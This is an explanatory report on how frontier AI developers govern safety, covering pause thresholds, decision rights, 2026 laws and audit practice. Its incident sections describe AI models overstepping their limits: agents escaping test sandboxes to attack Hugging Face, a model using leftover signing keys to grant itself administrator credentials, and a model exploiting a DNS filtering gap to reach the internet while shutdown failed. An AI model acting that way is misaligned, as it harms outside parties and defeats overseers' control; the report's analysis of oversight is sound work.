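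The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out much of this procedure in 2023 and added that companies should be prepared to pause if safeguards weren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the common features of developers' policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

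Thresholds are hard to define. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI has automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress fit into one. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold, so a year at double the pace would bring about 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

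Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes a steady pace of progress, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that a steady trend might continue, and that it wanted to detect the start of runaway acceleration. This is sensible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this same threshold.

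### Who recommends, who decides and who can refuse

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group, drawn from the company's leaders | In-house experts, who draft a risk report | Safety staff |
| Decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
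| Can refuse | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | The board and the Trust, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing | The same councils |
| Changes the rules | The chief executive, on the advisory group's recommendation and under board oversight | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust | Google |

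At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and approves relevant training and release decisions. The officer and the chief executive judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which ordinarily do not have to approve it.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company makes a marginal-risk argument when it accepts that its model is dangerous but argues that it adds little to the danger from other developers' models. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people subject to this veto is the first to judge whether it applies.

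In April 2026, the trustees gained some ways to test that judgement. They can request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewer it chooses. At least 200 employees also see the full report. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with every model, so the chief executive and the officer can start using a model inside the company between reports and explain the decision later.

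All three companies leave themselves room to change their safety commitments in response to competitors. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A careless company could therefore lead careful ones to lower their standards, even if nobody believed the danger had fallen.

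### One model's path through OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI trains a model called Heron that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. Staff test it and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group concludes that Heron has reached the High threshold, examines the safeguards and recommends three more weeks of work on blocking malicious requests.

The recommendation goes to Altman, who can accept it, reject it or leave the decision to someone he has designated. If a rival were about to launch a similar model, for example, the framework would let him decide that the existing safeguards are good enough, and the advisory group could not veto his decision.

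The Safety and Security Committee can still stop Altman. The framework gives the committee oversight of such decisions, and OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general strengthens its position. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its members could stop Heron's release over a danger that nobody had thought of when the company wrote the thresholds, without having to show that Altman had broken a rule.

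To use this power, the committee has to know that there is something to stop. Altman controls much of what it would need:

- The testers work for him, and he decides how much time and computing they get. A rushed test could miss what Heron can do.
- The members of the advisory group are company leaders, who may hesitate to recommend a delay that they expect him to refuse.
- Management's summary for the committee could describe the three weeks as desirable and leave out why the group wanted them.
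- He can influence the timing. A committee that hears of the dispute the night before the launch would have to halt it on very little evidence.

OpenAI's directors complained of this kind of dependence when they dismissed Altman in 2023. The committee can demand reports, but its members must first suspect that something is missing. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having the advisory group send its recommendations to the committee and the chief executive at the same time, a fixed number of days before any release.

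The committee's explicit power to halt also concerns releases. If Heron escaped from a test while it was still a research project, the committee might not find out until it had already caused damage.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of model capability. The policy said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy's purpose as keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The policy took other developers' conduct into account only through an escape clause.

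On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version (Anthropic, 2026), which doesn't contain the promise. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

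The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It also promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has passed the threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

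That leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or nobody can tell how careful the others are. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though it never needed a policy to give it that freedom. It now writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

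Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Others expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic can reply that the new policy is more honest. If its leaders had already decided that they wouldn't stop alone, keeping the promise would have misled staff and the public. The new policy also requires them to admit when a model poses a high absolute risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. This reply answers the charge of hypocrisy but not that of unreliability, because people had relied on the old promise when they joined Anthropic or defended it in public.

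The collective-action argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's chatbot, Anthropic prevents little harm by withholding its own. But if one of Anthropic's models escapes during a test and attacks a hospital, the harm is the same whether or not other companies were careless too. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to stop work on models it couldn't contain, and made only its other promises depend on what rivals did.

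### When a fixed rule is better than judgement

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers reversed the recommendation. The shuttle took off the next morning at about 36°F and broke apart, killing all seven people on board. A binding temperature limit would have stopped the launch that morning, because anyone could have checked the temperature and the engineers would not have had to persuade their managers or NASA.

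Fixed rules also delay safe models. Suppose a developer's tests flag ten models, only one of which would cause a disaster if released. A fixed rule delays all ten. If each delay costs $6 billion, the nine needless ones cost $54 billion. A leader with discretion releases the nine harmless models at once, but has a 20% chance of wrongly releasing the dangerous one too. The rule is better if the disaster would cost more than about $270 billion ($54 billion ÷ 0.2). If that chance were only 1%, the disaster would have to cost more than $5.4 trillion for the rule to be better.

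The choice depends largely on how much people trust the leader's judgement under pressure and how often the test gives false alarms. A company that has just promised investors rapid growth has good reason to bind itself in advance, because its leaders can predict which way they will later be tempted to err.

Anthropic's experience shows that overly precise rules can cause problems without making anyone safer. When it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It judged the breach harmless and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had led teams to rush. It had also promised a safety margin that its methods couldn't measure with confidence.

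A company that can edit its own rules may do so when they become inconvenient. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that such theft had little bearing on the threats in question. It may have been right, but outsiders would have found the argument more convincing a year earlier, before the company had a model waiting for release.

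A fixed rule works well when the trigger is a narrow, observable event and the company can easily reverse the halt, such as stopping a training run when a model reaches the internet. It works much less well for questions such as whether catastrophic risk is "contained", which people can argue about indefinitely. For such questions, it matters more who decides and whether someone independent can overrule them.

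### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The agents compromised accounts across four services. They were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI research model, and that the research model played the main role.

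OpenAI said on 21 July that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face. The day before, it had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had paused that model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but also said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

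OpenAI's investigation found that its training might have encouraged the behaviour. During one run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Another internal model had found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself an administrator's credentials. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it thought riskiest and did not monitor every test or training run that used tools.

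The main driver of the attack was a model that OpenAI had not released, so a decision about release would not have prevented it. The important decisions were whether to run the test, what the agents could access and who was watching. Research teams would normally make those decisions without asking the chief executive.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in its research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest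 planned run of this kind was still on hold.

Another reason, besides the attack, was that OpenAI had found on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. As its framework required, OpenAI slowed development and stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the news. The threshold had worked roughly as its designers intended, because a test result led to a costly restriction before anyone outside the company was hurt.

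The restriction did not last long. By early September OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, according to Fortune (2026). A Critical rating requires safeguards but does not prohibit release, so OpenAI could release the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. But it had written many of them in the preceding weeks, while customers were waiting for the model.

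The next halt followed another escape. On 20 September an internal research model was trying to answer a question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

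OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases a month earlier. If its monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call had 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the run. Reaching the internet from a closed environment was presumably such a breach, so the teams overran the limit by about two hours, even though the rule was clear and gave ordinary staff the authority to stop the run.

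OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the escape. It also abandoned the run involved and planned to retrain that model from scratch.

OpenAI's August post does not identify who ordered the halts and mentions neither the chief executive nor the Safety and Security Committee. TechSpot likewise attributes the September decision to the company. The framework gave that authority to Altman or someone he designated, so he probably ordered or agreed to the halts. The public can't tell whether a safety body pressed him to act. This matters because a chief executive who voluntarily orders a halt after a public embarrassment may not do so when the problem is still secret.

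OpenAI reported that the halts brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. In August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, as Anthropic had recently disclosed break-ins by its own models. Axios also pointed out that neither company was stopping.

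### The new halt system and safety cases

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to the public. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually attack the containment to find gaps. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job should stop automatically. A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported.

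The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. In September, most of the delay came earlier, between the alert and the decision to intervene. A working automatic stop would have prevented nearly all of the two-and-a-half-hour delay, but a faster switch would have shortened it very little. Outsiders most need to know how often the automatic stop works in unannounced drills.

OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot cause serious harm outside the company. One supporting claim would be that the model can't leave its environment, with records of attempted escapes as evidence. Another would be that staff could stop it in time if it escaped, with the results of shutdown drills as evidence. A reviewer can then reject a specific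 claim instead of having to judge the safety of the whole project at once.

Safety cases reverse the burden of proof by requiring a convincing argument for safety before work proceeds, whereas a threshold system lets work continue until a test shows danger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September halt, OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

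Safety cases have failed in aviation too. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a long service record was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer's staff could make the same mistake under pressure to resume training. The reviewer needs the power to reject a safety case and a bonus that doesn't depend on the launch.

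### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 place their main duties on the same group of large frontier developers. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice sets out how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

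| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Publish it and follow it | Under the code, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
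| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its published framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. A $1 million fine is a weak deterrent for the largest companies, since Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes between July and September.

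Companies can also choose which promises the law will enforce by putting them in separate documents. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU alongside its Preparedness Framework. This separation lets a company make ambitious promises in one document without being sued over them, but readers may assume that the better-known promises are the binding ones.

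American duties to report incidents are narrower than they sound. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may not have qualified. In June one of OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on an Australian government site that holds Medicare statistics, and the authorities there heard about it only in September. That month OpenAI began voluntarily publishing regular reports on its models' misbehaviour, starting with six cases (ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026)).

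The EU code covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which a developer must report within five days. It is less clear how far the code applies to models that a company has never released in Europe. OpenAI applies its legal framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade its oversight.

The EU is also the only one of the three that can take a model away from customers, because the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. None of these laws gives officials a clear power to stop a training run. In August, members of the US Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article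 on Rep. Lieu's website.

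## Internal risk functions, audit and safety culture

For now, only people inside a company can stop a dangerous training run, and they will do so only if they hear about the danger and take it seriously. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

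Banks and manufacturers divide risk work among people with different bosses to make it harder for managers to suppress such warnings. The best-known arrangement is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The teams whose work creates a risk are the first to control it. A risk office, which answers to senior executives, sets the rules and challenges those teams. Internal auditors check whether the teams and the risk office are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

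### How one escape would reach the board

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills in an environment that is supposed to be offline. The agent finds a gap in the network filter and contacts an outside server.

The research team stops the run, saves the logs and enters the escape in a company-wide register. Left to itself, the team would probably close the gap and start again the same afternoon, because it has a deadline and nobody was hurt.

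The risk office's staff read the register and find that four other teams use the same filter. They make all four replace it. They also notice that this is the third escape in two months, a pattern no single team could have seen, and the chief risk officer reports it to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Internal auditors later check whether the company would catch an escape that nobody had reported. They can't rely on the register for this, so they read a sample of raw transcripts and stage an escape without warning to see how the company responds. Such a drill might well have exposed OpenAI's faulty automatic shutdown before the escape in September.

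The committee can then compare two accounts. If the risk office has reported three escapes and the auditors estimate from their sample that there were about 20, the directors know that management's account is wrong, even if nobody lied to them.

| Who | Answers to | How the check could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research team | Head of research | Treats the escape as a software bug and never reports it |
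| Risk office | Chief executive | Lacks the standing to delay a team with a launch date |
| Internal audit | Board committee | Reads the shutdown procedure but never tests the shutdown |
| Board committee | Full board | Receives the auditors' report only after executives have softened it |

### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey of experts, proposed this division of work for AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). He argued it would expose risks that no team was managing and help boards oversee executives.

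Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) argued that internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate view of the danger and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledged that auditors slow a company down, that executives can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. He thought developers should start with what other industries already do instead of inventing something new.

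His proposal left most of the practical decisions open. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses four of them: what to audit, who should do it, how often, and how much the auditors may see.

They divide the possible scope into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
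| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities and blocks on harmful answers reflect the model's real behaviour | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response and the security of model weights | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision | Slowly | Low | Low |

Developers already pay outsiders to test their models, and these model-level tests give the most direct evidence of danger. But they can't show whether a thief could copy the weights, and their results soon go out of date as people find new ways to trick a model. For the escaped agent, a system-level audit matters most because it would show whether anyone would notice the escape, whereas a model-level test would show only that the agent can break out.

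Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheap because auditors have well-established methods for them and need little special equipment. The audits are cheap for the company, but an auditor who asks whether the chief executive ignored the risk office takes a considerable career risk. This is one reason for the audit chief to report to the board.

Audit staffing involves a trade-off between independence and secrecy. A company's own auditors know its systems and keep its secrets in-house, but they are colleagues of the people they examine and may own shares in the company. An outside firm is more independent, but sharing information with it creates more opportunities for leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

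It is hard to decide how often to audit developers because they release models so quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so a company audited annually would release about three models between audits. They recommend different schedules for different subjects. An annual check may be enough for the rules on who can override whom, while automated checks could test monitoring continuously. More frequent audits take more time from safety staff, who have to answer the auditors' questions.

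An auditor might need information ranging from organisation charts and written procedures to staff interviews, incident records, logs and code. Charts show how a company is supposed to work, so an auditor who sees nothing else can't find out whether it actually works that way. But anyone with access to the logs and code is another person for a spy to bribe or hack. A company can reduce this danger by giving auditors access in tiers, limiting how long the access lasts and how much they can retrieve, or making them read the most sensitive material in a secure room they can't take anything out of.

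The paper applies auditing standards to a new industry, with no record of audits at frontier developers to learn from. It found little evidence in 2025 that any assurance work at these companies covered governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks.

### The White House Accord

Ten months later, six companies promised to build something similar. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

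- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering outside systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

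Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

The layers resemble the three lines model, but reporters described the internal team's role differently. Mascellino describes a team that checks the controls, as an internal auditor does. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) describes one that manages them. If a company follows Deutscher's version, the team will be judging its own work, and only the outside auditor will be independent of the people who run the controls. Deutscher also notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices and that their guardrails had not always worked.

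Zuckerberg said the companies wanted Americans to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He also said their boards would independently review the auditors' reports. He and Amodei called the Accord a start. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

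The September text contained no dates, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it named no auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole, though her firm sells AI assurance and would profit if accreditation became compulsory.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing. This prompted the first action by the government's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

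The companies agreed to their December and January deadlines at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. They are to hire auditors by the end of the year, and to publish a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, Stan reports. The wording on board committees is weaker. The companies "will aim to" convene them by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

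A company that misses a date faces no clear penalty. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to monitor, or set a date for fully implementing the safeguards. None of the published commitments gives the public a right to see the auditors' findings. The new dates still make the Accord easier to judge, because by February anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met.

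### What European rules and American courts require

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further into how a company should organise itself. The eighth commitment in its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assign four jobs: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring it, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. Whoever is in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. That rule separates the risk office from the research teams, which the Accord's four layers don't clearly do.

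The Code also requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for these jobs. It does not require a particular kind of audit team. Gomez and colleagues explain that the developer can decide how to organise assurance but must report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

The commitment also requires Signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. In the Code's examples, leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys should show that employees are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Surveys are a weak measure if staff suspect that their manager can identify them, but a regulator can at least ask for the results and see whether they are getting worse.

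Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent comes from court decisions about directors' duties. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery reviewed a settlement over Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after its staff made improper payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they set up no such system at all or consciously ignore the information they receive through it.

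Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to prove bad faith and not just carelessness. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". But it has become more of a threat to boards since *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders, its board had no committee for food safety and no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let their lawsuit go ahead, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

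Shareholders brought a similar case against Boeing's directors after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court refused to dismiss the claim in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Model safety is surely mission critical for a company that warns investors about catastrophe. A developer incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic and OpenAI are, would therefore take a legal risk if its board received no regular safety reports. However, Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty of oversight to violations of law, and have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. California's SB 53 may matter because it creates legal requirements for safety frameworks, which gives the board compliance to monitor.

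| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | Caremark duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Developers that sign | Directors of Delaware companies |
| Internal structure | A team that checks the controls, and an independent board committee | Separate responsibility for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Any reporting system that directors set up in good faith |
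| Risk culture | Not among the four layers | Signatories must promote a healthy one | No separate requirement |
| If a company falls short | No clear penalty | Possible fines under the AI Act | Shareholders can sue, and any damages usually go to the company |

The Caremark duty has the most serious consequences for individual directors, but it is also the easiest to meet. Directors who read a report every quarter, even a poor one, and record the discussion in the board's minutes will usually be safe from shareholder lawsuits unless they ignore an obvious warning.

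### How safety frameworks score on governance

Published safety frameworks give outsiders some idea of which internal checks a company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports an assessment of 12 of them by researchers at SaferAI. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance.

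The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge within the company, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. A framework scores 0% on a criterion that it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than wording such as "we may consider".

| Developer | Governance score | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
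| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 18% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Yet a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, higher than the equivalent score for any other group of criteria. The companies could therefore improve their governance without waiting for new science, but they may need it to get better at measuring a model's dangers.

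Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point overall, but OpenAI leads by about 33% to 29% if the governance scores are left out. A reader who cares more about whether a company can identify and measure risks than about its governance would rank OpenAI first.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

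A bigger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for auditing after choosing an incompetent auditor. Risk culture is the hardest item to score this way, because a company can easily copy a sentence about openness from a rival, and no framework would have revealed that executives were dismissing warnings.

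### Production pressure and accepted warnings

The best evidence on how organisations come to ignore warnings comes from investigations of disasters. The managers who approved Challenger's last launch had known for years about damage to the part that failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. Engineers found the first damage in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. They studied it and decided that the ring had enough safety margin, so flights continued. When more rings came back damaged, the earlier safe landings became part of the argument for the next launch.

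The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "the normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the reviews and signatures were in order. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Instead, pressure to launch had gradually influenced which risks looked acceptable.

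Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, gave an example of this reasoning. The gas had once burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any burning, so the damage showed that the engineers didn't understand what was happening.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competitor as well as a schedule. It launched the programme in 2011, when Airbus was winning large orders for a more efficient rival. The plane had software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. Two 737 MAX crashes,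 in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Some Boeing employees also certified parts of the plane on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained. A committee of the US House of Representatives found the survey during its investigation after the crashes. The survey had given Boeing a clear warning about its safety culture, but this did not prevent the crashes.

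The same thing can happen at AI developers. If an agent escapes and only posts something harmless, the outcome reassures its developer, and after several such escapes staff may start to see them as a normal part of testing. One defence is to set the limit in advance. If a company has written that it expects no unauthorised connections, even a harmless one shows that something is wrong with the containment, and the research team has to explain it before restarting. This defence can still fail if the company keeps granting exceptions, as NASA did with its own design standard.

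Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They found that even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations if he saw a danger. In a well-known case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The carrier's aircraft landed elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the sailor's commander praised him at a ceremony the next day.

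The whole crew learned from that ceremony that they could safely admit a mistake, even an expensive one. A developer could hold a similar ceremony for a researcher who reports that their own configuration error let an AI agent out of containment. This takes little effort and may encourage reporting more than a written policy does, because staff learn from what happens to their colleagues.

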